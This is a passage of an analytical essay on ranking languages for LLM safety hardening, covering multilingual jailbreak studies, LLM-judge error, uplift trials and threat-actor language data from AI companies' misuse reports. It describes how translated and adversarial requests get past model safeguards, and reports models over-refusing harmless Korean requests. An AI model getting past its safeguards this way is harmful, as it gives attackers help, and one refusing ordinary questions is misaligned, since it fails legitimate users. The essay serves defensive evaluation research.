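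Migone found failures concentrated in certain language families, in a pattern that most of the models shared. It would be useful to know which families, since that would let a developer make an informed guess about hundreds of untested languages. An earlier account with the same number of models and languages, Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), does name them. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families of Africa than in low-resource Indo-European languages. (Odds exaggerate: if the Indo-European rate were 20%, the African rates would be about 29% to 32%.)

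A press release from Welo Data (2026) names Fernando Migone as its vice president of research and innovation. The company sells multilingual training data and evaluation, and it tells developers that they need multilingual testing. This commercial interest is no reason to discard the results, and the October paper is much more cautious than the marketing. It reports that the languages in which models fail most also tend to be the ones in which the translated requests are garbled, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the shared pattern is due to safeguards and how much to the translator.

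I think this is consistent with the 1% figure from Zhang and colleagues. Their set had ten languages, of which Javanese and Swahili were about the hardest to translate. The 78 languages include some that are much harder, and the 2025 account describes commercial machine translation with human checks on samples. Translation probably matters little in Thai but a great deal in languages with barely any text for translation software to learn from.

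In Migone, the variation between models remained after every control, meaning that some models do worse in a given language than the shared pattern would predict. A developer can therefore look for weaknesses at little expense by sending the same translated requests to several other companies' models and finding the languages where its own model does much worse. A garbled translation would affect every model, so such a gap is more likely to be a real weakness. The check will miss languages in which every model is equally bad.

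The paper also reports an unstable ranking of models. Nine of the ten models changed places across three ways of adjusting for English safety, even though their answers stayed the same. This is a reason not to declare one company's model safer than another's on such figures. It isn't evidence about the ranking of languages, but I would want to see the same test done on languages before relying on that ranking.

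### Who grades the answers

No developer can pay people to read a million answers, so nearly all of these studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. If the judge is less accurate in some languages than in others, its mistakes will look like differences in safeguards.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* gives the best evidence on this, because the participating institutes had people grade the answers too. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The requests covered privacy violations, intellectual property violations, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions. Going by the human grades, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. (The rest weren't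 all bypasses. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and the models sometimes produced gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.)

The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. The judge's error was thus about as large as the differences it was supposed to measure. The error did not follow the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese had the highest disagreement and Kiswahili was among the better languages. Each language had its own small group of graders, so some of the variation may come from differences in how strict they were.

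The most common cause was that the judge passed an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to supply the harmful content. This mistake makes safeguards look better than they are. The exercise found such answers in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, among other languages.

A small calculation shows how this can reorder a list. Let m be the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

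measured rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the true bypass rate is 10% in both English and Telugu, and f is 2% in both. If the judge misses 10% of harmful answers in English and 30% in Telugu, the measured rates are 10.8% and 8.8%. Telugu looks safer only because the judge reads it badly. A developer who knows m and f can undo the error:

p = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

For a model with strong safeguards, the larger problem is f, the rate at which the judge flags harmless answers. If 1% of the model's answers are actually harmful, a judge with the same English error rates will flag about 2.9%, and most of those will be harmless.

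Overall agreement between judge and human is a poor measure of m. If 4% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with a perfect human grader 96% of the time. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, people checked 185 answers and agreed with the judge less often on the ones it had labeled unsafe, which are the ones that determine p.

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, against two human evaluators in every language, and it matched them on 93% and 97% of answers. But they checked only 30 answers per language, and at these bypass rates only a handful of those would be harmful. Native speakers read the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, while answers in the other foreign languages were read through Google Translate. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, agreement averaged about 0.75 in the three languages with native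 speakers and about 0.91 in the six without. Swahili, Arabic and Korean scored a perfect 1. I would not take this as evidence that the judge is perfect in Swahili, because the score may be luck, given the small samples, or a person reading a machine translation may miss the same things as the judge.

The measured bypass rate also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the rate for one version of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7% on the same answers. Verdicts from three judges differed most often in Javanese, the language whose rank a developer might most want to know.

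### Plain requests and adversarial ones

Most figures so far come from people simply asking for something harmful. A serious attacker who is refused will try something cleverer, and the languages where safeguards fail most often may be different for those attacks.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages, using plain requests and two published jailbreak techniques. High-resource languages were safer under plain requests, as earlier work would predict, but tended to be less safe under the jailbreaks. No language was the safest throughout. Averaged over the models, English went from the safest language to the least safe under one of the techniques, while Telugu went from near the bottom to the safest. The paper's suggested explanation is that models understand complicated requests, including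 those designed to mislead them, better in high-resource languages.

The averages again hide differences between models. The reversal is clearest in the open-weight models, some of which gave harmful answers in English almost every time. By contrast, under one technique on one of the two test sets, Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger closed model, gave no harmful answers in English but gave them to nearly half the requests in Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* also found that protection against adversarial requests was the weakest of its five categories, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of these requests acceptably.

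I think a list based on catastrophic risk should give more weight to the adversarial figures, because someone trying to build a weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal. A list based on fairness would give more weight to the plain figures, which are closer to what ordinary speakers of a language encounter when they ask a model for something they shouldn't have. The two lists could therefore rank languages differently even if a developer measures p correctly for both.

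### A procedure for measuring p

The developer should test every language with the same set of requests, each in a plain and an adversarial version. The set needs requests about weapons and cyberattacks, which general multilingual sets cover thinly, though *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) is built around national security. Each harmful request should have a harmless twin, so that the developer can report over-refusal alongside the bypass rate, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) does for each language. Without the twins, the results wouldn't show whether a model reached a bypass rate of nearly zero by refusing everything.

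A native speaker should then check whether each translated request is still harmful. If a request is harmless in even one language, the developer should discard it in all of them. The joint exercise ran into this problem when its Cantonese graders, who worked in Canada, found that some requests about copyright were legal there. Requests about nerve agents should be less prone to this. The developer should also test the model's competence in each language by asking it harmless technical questions of similar difficulty.

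The developer should send each request to the model about ten times. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one answer per request recovered 24% of the underlying pattern, and ten answers recovered 73%. Repetition also helps distinguish between languages with the same average bypass rate. Suppose the rate is 10% in two languages, but in the first a tenth of the requests get past the safeguards every time and the rest never do, while in the second every request gets through one time in ten. An attacker who picks one request and tries it ten times has a 10% chance of succeeding in the first language and a 65% chance in the second. Low-resource languages are probably closer to the second, because their answers vary more. The developer should therefore report how many requests got through at least once, as well as the average bypass rate.

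Validating the judge takes more human grading than most studies have done, and the graders have to read the language. At a bypass rate of 4%, a random hundred answers contain about four harmful ones, too few to estimate what share the judge misses. It helps to run two judges from different companies, send the graders extra answers on which the judges disagree, and then adjust for the oversampling. Once the developer has estimated m and f for each language, it can correct the bypass rates.

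The rates then need error bars. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports 35 unsafe answers across five languages other than English, with five to eight out of 75 in each, and none in English. The 95% range is about 3% to 15% for five out of 75, about 5% to 20% for eight, and zero to about 5% for English. These results support the claim that safeguards are weaker in the other five languages as a group, but they don't support ranking the five. Yoruba's 24% rate on one part of the test is based on six answers that a machine labeled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker has read.

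Larger samples help, but ten repeats of one request provide less information than ten different requests, and a calculation that treats them alike will give error bars that are much too narrow. Distinguishing a bypass rate of 5% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence takes about 70 different requests in each language. Distinguishing 5% from 8% takes more than 1,000, over three times as many as MultiJail has. Comparing languages on the same requests reduces these numbers somewhat. The best current models rarely fail, and even a result of no failures in 315 requests is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

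When testers measure many languages, some will look bad by chance. If 78 languages all had a true failure rate of 30% and testers sent about 270 separate requests in each, the worst measured rate would typically be near 37% and the best near 23%. The developer should retest the languages with the highest measured rates, using new requests, before spending money on hardening them, and expect some of those rates to fall.

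These measurements have to be made for each model and repeated when the model changes. The results will usually be a few groups of languages, with clear differences between the groups and ties within them. If Swahili and Javanese are tied on p, their order on the list should depend on something else.

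## Checking whether the answers would help cause mass harm

A model can answer more harmful requests in Swahili than in English without making a weapon any easier to build. Most safety test sets cover topics like theft, fraud and insults. A model that explains in Swahili how to pick a lock has failed such a test, but the user could have learned as much from a locksmith's video. To judge the danger, a developer also needs to estimate u, the share of the English uplift that remains in the other language.

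### Getting an answer and getting a useful one

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures a model's willingness to help with dangerous requests separately from its ability to do so. It tests willingness with requests about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, because older test sets mostly covered ordinary crime. It tests ability with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in the same fields, which models rarely refuse because the questions are harmless in themselves. A developer could translate both sets and score willingness and ability in each language.

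Models can also do worse once someone has got past their refusals. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless biology and math questions, got past the refusals in eight different ways, and marked the answers. They define the tax as the share of accuracy lost:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% right after a bypass, the tax is 25%. One of the eight methods was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. On the hardest competition math, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 40% of its accuracy when the questions were translated. Across the eight methods, success at getting past refusals did not predict how good the answers were. If the same is true across languages, we can't infer much about u from a ranking by p. These models are old, though, and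 the loss may be smaller now.

Even excellent answers may add little to what a person could find elsewhere. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study run by Amazon, 527 people with little scientific training wrote attack plans, some using an unreleased model and others using only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They rated the model's instructions on chemical weapons as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, but access to the model did not improve the chemical plans enough to pass the study's threshold. Only the radiological plans improved enough to pass it. Amazon added safeguards in that area before release, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

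So a high bypass rate doesn't show catastrophic risk even if all the requests are about weapons.

### What happened in Korean

Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, and the Korea AI Safety Institute published *ROK-FORTRESS* in May 2026. It is the most useful study so far for this question, because it grades how harmful each answer is and focuses on national security. Of its 1,235 tasks, 389 concern CBRN weapons and explosives, and the rest cover political violence, crime and leaks of military or infrastructure secrets.

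The researchers varied the language and the national setting separately. They wrote English and Korean versions of 565 tasks that don't depend on a country. The other 670 tasks mention particular places or institutions, and each has four versions, in English or Korean and set in the United States or South Korea. Native speakers adapted the settings, for example by replacing an American test site with a Korean one. The setting matters because a person in Seoul is more likely to ask about Seoul than about Chicago, and translation alone would not change the city.

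Each task comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer. They ask whether it names a dangerous material, for instance, or explains how to obtain it, turn it into a weapon or deliver it. Korean policy experts gave each kind of help a weight from 1 to 3 for each subject area. In the CBRN and explosives tasks, naming a material counts 1, obtaining it counts 2, and making or delivering a weapon counts 3 each. The score for one answer is:

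score = 100 × (total weight of the questions answered yes) / (total weight of all the questions)

A refusal scores zero. With four questions weighted 1, 2, 3 and 3, an answer that only names a material scores 11 out of 100, and one that only explains delivery scores 33.

Scoring what answers contain is much better than counting refusals, but the average over many tasks can still mislead. A model that gives a 20-point answer to every request averages 20, the same as a model that refuses four requests in five and answers the fifth completely, but an attacker would much prefer the second model. Someone worried about mass harm should therefore look at how many answers score near 100. The score also doesn't account for whether a Korean speaker could have found the same information in a library.

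Of 14 models tested with adversarial requests, 12 had lower harm scores in Korean than in English on tasks that don't depend on a country. The average drop was about 10 points, ranging from 7.9 for CBRN and explosives to 12.9 for leaked secrets. Moving the setting to South Korea lowered scores by about another 4 points.

Some of this gap could come from LLM judges misreading Korean. The researchers used a panel of three judges, chosen partly because it worked reasonably well in both languages, and had people grade 97 of the tasks. The human graders also gave all five models they checked lower scores in Korean, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The LLM judges did worst on CBRN and explosives, which makes the 7.9 figure less certain.

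The researchers then removed the jailbreak tricks and made the same requests in a sentence or two. This time they counted how many requests each model answered, without grading the harm. The models answered 9.6% on average, and the gap between the languages nearly vanished. That small average combines two opposite results:

| Models | Adversarial requests: fall in harm score in Korean | Plain requests: fall in share answered in Korean |
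|---|---|---|
| Five closed models | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Five open models | 13.7 points | −6.0 points |
| All 14, including four Korean models | about 10 points | 0.9 points |

Closed models were safer in Korean under both adversarial and plain requests. Open models looked much safer in Korean under adversarial requests but were less safe under plain ones. This is probably because the testers had refined their tricks in English, mostly against American models, and the tricks worked less well once translated. If so, much of the 13.7-point difference comes from weaker attacks and is little evidence about the safeguards.

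That also affects which attackers the figures describe. Someone who translates an English attack into Korean will face roughly the same conditions as in the study. A Korean speaker would write the attack in Korean and keep adjusting it until it worked, so the adversarial figures probably understate the risk from attackers who work only in Korean. *ROK-FORTRESS* mentions two other Korean test sets, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, in which attacks succeeded more often when requests were adapted to Korean culture. Those sets cover broader kinds of harm and wrote their requests differently, but they are a reason not to treat the findings on Korean as settled.

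### Caution that also blocks harmless questions

Each harmful task in *ROK-FORTRESS* has a harmless partner on a similar subject. Closed models refused 7.0% of the harmless requests in English and 11.3% in Korean translation. When the setting was Korean too, they refused 14.7%, about double the English rate. Open models refused 4.6%, 5.9% and 7.9% under the same three conditions.

Translating requests into Korean raised the closed models' refusals by 4.7 points for harmful requests and 4.3 points for harmless ones, so most of the extra caution was indiscriminate. Refusals don't explain the whole gap in harm scores, because even when models did answer, the answers were less harmful in Korean for 12 of the 14 models.

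It would be useful to know why. The models may have held back more in Korean, or their answers may have been less informed or less well explained. If the answers were worse in either of these last two ways, u for Korean is below 1 and could rise with the next release.

For the closed models in this study, Korean would be a fairly low priority if languages were ranked by catastrophic risk. It might rank higher if they were ranked by fairness, because the models' safety in Korean comes with refusals of reasonable questions from ordinary speakers. More refusal training would not help with either problem. The models need to learn to tell harmful requests in Korean from harmless ones.

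### Whether any of this applies to Swahili

Korean has plenty of text, and several companies build models especially for it. The study shows that safeguards can be stronger in another language than in English, that this result can reverse when the requests are simpler, and that closed and open models can differ in which language has the stronger safeguards. Testers in any language should design their tests to catch such reversals.

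The size and direction of the Korean gap don't carry over to Swahili or Javanese. Less safety training in those languages would tend to make models answer harmful requests more often. Less training text overall would make the answers worse, and might stop the model from understanding the request. The first effect raises the risk and the second lowers it, and the second is probably small in Korean. The plain-request result for open models is perhaps the better hint, since it fits what Zhang and colleagues found for many requests in Javanese and Swahili. But the Korean results give no evidence about which of those two languages to harden first.

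### Languages that look safe because the model cannot cope

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested models that read both text and images in 12 languages. One of them, PALO, learned most of its languages late, from translated training examples. It gave unsafe answers to 24–33% of harmful text requests in English, Spanish, French and Chinese, but only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu.

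PALO rarely refused in Bengali or Urdu either, although those figures alone would put both languages at the bottom of the list. Instead, it described pictures that weren't there, repeated itself or went off topic, which the researchers call "safety-by-failure."

They also tested Qwen3-VL, whose training included many languages throughout, and found the reverse pattern. It gave unsafe answers to 3% of requests in English, 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali. Its safety training was clearly stronger than PALO's, at least in English, but it was more dangerous than PALO in Bengali because it understood the requests.

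The two models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't show how one model changes as it improves. Both models are also small, and the requests covered general harms. It is still plausible from this comparison that a language can go from apparently safe to unsafe when a developer upgrades its model, even if nobody weakens the safeguards.

The change could be large, because better understanding raises both p and u. Suppose p for Bengali rises from 0.06 to 0.16, as it did between these two models, and u rises from 0.3 to 0.8 (invented figures). Then p×u rises from 0.018 to 0.128, about sevenfold. A developer who had measured only p would expect the risk to grow less than threefold.

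Some tests unintentionally measure a model's inability to answer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* dropped a group of requests about copyright because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Counting the failed Yoruba lyrics as safe answers would have made the Yoruba safeguards look better than they were.

Testers can sort answers into refusals, harmful answers and failures to understand. A language with few harmful answers is probably safe for now if many of the other answers are refusals. If many are failures to understand, the developer should keep the language on a watch list and test it again at each release.

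### How much ability is lost outside English

Recent measurements suggest that the best models lose fairly little performance in widely used languages compared with English, and more in languages such as Swahili. Hardening other languages could wait if models were nearly useless outside English, but these results suggest they are not.

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) tested seven AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, in English and ten other languages. The agents used email, a calendar and other apps on a simulated phone, and had three attempts at each task. Outside English, the success rate fell by 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7, and 18.4 for the weakest performer, a small open-weight Qwen model.

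Translation faults and grading errors inflated these figures. The researchers attribute about 55% of the gap to the agents themselves. If that share held for the two best results, the real loss would be about five points. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks in English would then keep about 93% of its English performance.

The loss was mostly in using tools and writing the final answer, and much less in calculation. Larger models from the same family did not have a smaller gap, and more reasoning did not close it. Cyberattacks also depend on tools, but u is probably closer to 1 for them than these results suggest. This test translated the emails, contacts and calendar entries as well as the instructions, whereas giving an agent instructions in Turkish doesn't change the code on the computer it is attacking. Once the agent understands the goal, the language may matter little.

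Most of the difficulty with science questions seems to be in understanding them. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) traced most of the loss on math and science problems to that step. Models often translate the question into English and then reason in English. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that this usually gives better results than reasoning in the user's language, although the translation sometimes introduces errors the model would otherwise have avoided.

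*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) isolated the understanding step. The researchers trained a separate model to reason in each language, then gave it the same math, science and coding questions in that language and in English. Every model did better with the English questions, whichever language it reasoned in. Asking in Swahili instead of English lowered performance about four times as much as asking in the European languages did.

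If the model already has the knowledge and is only weak at reading Swahili, u could rise quickly as models get better at reading it. Tests in English would give no warning, because the developer would not have added any dangerous knowledge.

These scores may also make u look too high. According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), common multilingual tests mostly measure reasoning and factual recall, and reveal little about language skill. A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly in Swahili and still be unable to write the clear instructions that someone following a laboratory procedure needs.

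Small losses in reliability can add up, too. Suppose a project has ten steps that all have to work, and help in some language is 95% as reliable as help in English at each step. The chance of finishing the project is then about 60% of the chance in English. This overstates the loss if people notice their mistakes and ask again. Software usually reports an error immediately, but a failed experiment may take days to notice, so the losses should compound more for biology and chemistry than for hacking.

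None of these studies measures u, because none asks what the person could have done without the model.

### An uplift test for one language

The basic trial compares two groups of novices who speak the language. One group can use the model, and the other can use any resource except AI. Both attempt harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones, and experts grade the results. To calculate u, the developer runs the same trial in English and divides one uplift by the other.

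Here is an example with invented scores out of 100:

| Language | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Swahili | 10 | 46 | 36 |

With the model, the Swahili group scores two thirds as well as the English group, but u is 0.9 because Swahili speakers had less to begin with. A developer who compared the model's accuracy in the two languages would have guessed that u was 0.66.

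A high u doesn't always mean a high risk, though. If an attack needs a score of 60 to succeed, the English speaker reaches that score with the model and the Swahili speaker doesn't. The developer should report the final scores alongside u.

#### What the control group may use

The hardest part of setting the baseline is deciding whether the control group may use translation software. Many people who would type only Swahili into a chatbot can have their browser translate an English web page. If translation raised the control score from 10 to 25, the uplift would fall to 21 and u to about 0.53. The developer could run the control both with and without translation software, or find out whether people in that language community normally use it.

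A language with little technical writing may still have a decent baseline, because people can copy a video demonstration without following much of the narration. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete laboratory tasks, with or without AI models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants had to know enough English to follow written protocols, so the results may not hold for people who don't.

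For a switcher, the baseline is whatever they can read in their own language. They also have to translate the model's answer, which lowers its value. The same language can therefore have a different u for switchers than for its speakers, and the developer should measure u for the attackers it is worried about.

#### What to ask and how to grade it

The safeguards should be off during the test. Otherwise refusals would lower the scores, and the developer would count them in both p and u. Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers.

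Written problems are cheaper than laboratory work but can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on problems they could solve at a computer. In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the group without AI. An analysis of all the tasks together estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times, with an uncertainty range that included no benefit. Written tests probably exaggerate how much a model helps in practice, but they may still be adequate for comparing languages, since the manual skill that laboratory work requires doesn't depend on the language used.

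In the written study, the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. A developer who tests only the model therefore can't tell how much of its ability users could draw on. People may be better at questioning a model in their own language, which would raise u for single-language attackers.

Graders should score how accurate and complete each step is, because so few people finish the whole task. In the laboratory trial, finishing rates hardly differed between the groups, but the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical and two operational experts grade each plan, and brought in another when scores were far apart.

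The technical graders should be native speakers who work in the field. Even they may be too generous, because a microbiologist who trained in English can often guess what a garbled Swahili term was meant to be, while a novice would be stuck. It would help to have a few novices also read each answer and explain what they would do next.

#### How precise the result can be

Almost nobody could run a study like this in 20 languages. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants for one study of one model. Even a study in a single language can have too few participants. With its final completion rates, the laboratory trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Telling a u of 0.7 from a u of 0.9 would take far more people than that trial had.

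A developer can start with the harmless technical questions it already uses to test competence in each language, and add some that need a full written explanation. Native speakers can check a sample of the answers. The full trial is worth running only where the result could change a decision, such as for a language with a high bypass rate and answers of uncertain quality. If the bypass rate is close to zero because the model reliably refuses, a precise estimate of u would hardly matter.

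For most languages, the developer will end up with a rough grade: the answers help nearly as much as they would in English, help partly, or barely help. This grade is enough to keep a language off the top of the list when its safeguards fail often but the answers barely help, though it can't determine the order of two languages with the same grade and similar bypass rates.

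## Finding out which languages threat actors use

A weak safeguard in Persian matters more if someone planning an attack writes to the model in Persian. The formula for the average attacker accounts for this with w, the share of single-language attackers who use each language, but nobody has measured w. The closest thing to data is the reports that AI companies publish about people they have banned for misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had stopped and reported since February 2024. Most of these reports omit the language people used to write to the model, and very few of the cases involve mass harm, so counting the most common languages in them would be a weak basis for deciding which to harden first.

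### Four meanings of "an actor's language"

When a report calls an operation Chinese, "Chinese" may refer to the operators' native language, the language they typed to the model, the language they wanted the output in, or the language of their targets. These often differ. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that both typed in Simplified Chinese. One group, which attacked US tariffs and technology policy, asked for output mostly in English, but also in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan.

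The table compares that operation with five others. OpenAI reported four of them in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and its 2025 report, and Anthropic reported the Syrian one in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Operation | Likely native language | Language typed | Output | People targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts attacking US tariffs | Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English, Chinese, Italian, Japanese | Several countries, including Taiwan |
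| Emails offering paid consulting | Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English | US officials and analysts |
| Articles on African politics | Russian | Mainly English | Not stated | Readers in several African countries |
| Comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader | Mixed | Russian, and English from a user in Pakistan | Argentinian Spanish | Argentines |
| Malware and phishing | Korean | Korean | Korean | Probably Korean speakers |
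| Recruiting informants in Syria | Not stated, but not Arabic | Chinese | Chinese, Syrian Arabic | Arabic speakers in Syria |

The language a threat actor types in matters most for hardening, because the model has to recognize a dangerous request in that language. The output language matters too, since some classifiers check the answer. Most multilingual tests use the same language for the request and the expected answer, so they would miss a weakness that appears only when someone asks in Chinese for an answer in Italian.

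The output languages in these cases are poor evidence of which languages people would use to ask for help making weapons, though. A propagandist chooses the output language to suit an audience, but someone who wants help making a weapon needs an answer they can read. The Italian posts are therefore a reason to expect more Italian propaganda, but not questions about nerve agents in Italian.

A person's native language is a fair guess at the language they will type in, though it can be wrong. The writer of the articles on African politics probably worked from Russia, but they typed mainly in English and used Russian only for instructions attributed to a manager.

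In most of the other cases the operators did type their likely native language, which seems to support the idea that many attackers use only one. But the argument is partly circular, because investigators treat the language typed as evidence of where someone comes from. For example, the people sending the consulting emails claimed to work for a company in Hong Kong, but OpenAI judged that they were in mainland China because they typed Simplified characters, while people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. They would have been harder to place if they had typed English. Published cases will therefore tend to show people typing their native language, even if many others don't.

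### What Anthropic's 37 cases reveal

Anthropic's report covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from a section on rival labs that trained their models on Claude's answers, it describes 37 cases:

| Harm area | Cases | Cases that state the language typed | Other languages stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 6 | 0 | Operators speak Russian (3 cases, one also Ukrainian), French (2) or Chinese (1) |
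| Influence operations | 9 | 1 (Persian) | A Russian-speaking operator in one case; output in Bengali, Russian, Spanish, Arabic, Urdu and others |
| Surveillance | 10 | 2 (Chinese, Persian) | Output in Chinese, Arabic, Persian, English and German |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | Output in Chinese (4 cases), one of which also had output in Russian and English |
| Biological misuse | 5 | 0 | None |
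| Scams | 1 | 0 | None |
| Total | 37 | 3 | |

So the language the actor typed in is not given for 34 of the 37 cases. It is also unclear in one of the other three, the Syrian case, because Anthropic writes only that the actor "worked in Chinese," which may not refer to the prompts.

All six cyber cases include a language that the operators speak, but it isn't necessarily the one they typed. A French-speaking hacktivist who stole data from European political parties may well have typed French, but could also have typed English, the language of most programming documentation. The language of the output can suggest what the user typed. For example, someone who asks for a 200-page weapons proposal in Chinese probably typed Chinese. But this method isn't reliable enough to use routinely. In the Syrian case, it would have led a developer to record Arabic for someone who couldn't write it.

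#### The biological cases

These five cases are the closest to catastrophic misuse. Two involved research that could make a virus more dangerous (chikungunya in one, bird flu in the other), one concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two concerned venoms and toxins. Anthropic does not give the language used in any of them, and it withholds the countries and institutions. The people involved are working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm, and it says that identifying them could endanger them. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means that the most relevant cases can't be included in a count of languages.

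Knowing which country the researchers were in would not be enough to tell which language they used. They got around Anthropic's controls on regions it doesn't serve, and Anthropic names China, Russia and Iran as examples. A scientist in any of these countries might write a grant application in the national language but discuss the data in English, since so much of the scientific literature is in English. One of the accounts also belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the main language typed on that account might not have been the virologist's.

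Anthropic's way of finding such work limits the evidence further. In one search, it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search that starts from certain states' institutions will mostly find those states' languages, and it can't show whether a novice in Germany or Brazil is asking about the same subjects.

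#### The 832 cyber accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts 13,873 observed actions by attack technique and gives each account a risk score, but it reports nothing about language or nationality.

Even if they had, the sample would have been a problem, because they chose accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques. That might leave out accounts whose conversations investigators struggled to read. Four in five of the actors also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where much of what the model reads is code or the output of other programs, so ordinary language may be a small part of the input for these actors.

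Anthropic wrote a summary of what each account did, so it could presumably also record which language each account used and publish totals without identifying anyone. A table of languages by harm area would inform this decision more than all the case studies together.

### How far eleven cases go

OpenAI states more often than Anthropic which language threat actors typed in. It did so for eight operations in its reports from October 2025, February 2026 and June 2026, and Anthropic did so for three, which makes eleven in total. The last column of this table shows how large or small each language's true share could be if these eleven were a random sample of all operations.

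| Language typed | Operations | 95% range for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 17–77% |
| Russian | 3 | 6–61% |
| Persian | 2 | 2–52% |
| English | 2 | 2–52% |
| Korean | 1 | 0–41% |
| Any other given language | 0 | 0–28% |

(Two operations used both Russian and English, so the counts add up to 13.)

The ranges overlap so much that the ranking means very little. Even a language that nobody typed in these cases, such as Swahili, could account for more than a quarter of operations and be missing by chance. If all 37 of Anthropic's cases stated the language typed, the upper limit on an absent language's share would fall only to about 9%. Lowering it to 1% would take around 370 cases.

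The count for English is probably so low because companies mention the language a threat actor typed in only when it seems notable, and English usually doesn't. A developer who took the count at face value would rank English equal to Persian.

None of the eleven operations involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three involved malware, and the other eight were propaganda, surveillance or attempts to recruit people. Later reports are also about propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation.

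The cyber cases in Anthropic's report are closer to catastrophic misuse, but they describe espionage, theft, extortion and hacktivism, with no sign of an attempt to cause mass harm. None of the 37 cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. People who run fake news sites presumably have little in common with people who would attempt a biological attack. At most, these cases show that people working for certain governments use American models, and which languages some of them type in.

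The reports also show little about how many attackers switch languages. No case describes someone who met a refusal and tried again in another language, though some actors reworded the request or moved to another company's model. Switching languages may be rare, but the reports seldom mention language at all, so they would be unlikely to record it.

### Who gets caught and who gets written about

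The number of published cases in a language depends on three things:

published cases = actors × share detected × share of those published

Suppose that 100 threat actors write in Chinese and 60 in Urdu. The developer detects half of the Chinese users and a tenth of the Urdu users, because its classifiers and reviewers are weaker in Urdu. It then publishes a tenth of the Chinese cases it detected and a twentieth of the Urdu ones, which it understands less well. On average, it would publish 5 Chinese cases and 0.3 Urdu cases, so readers would probably see several in Chinese and none in Urdu. These figures are invented, but classifiers do lose accuracy in some languages, as earlier sections described, and nobody outside the companies knows how much this distorts the reports.

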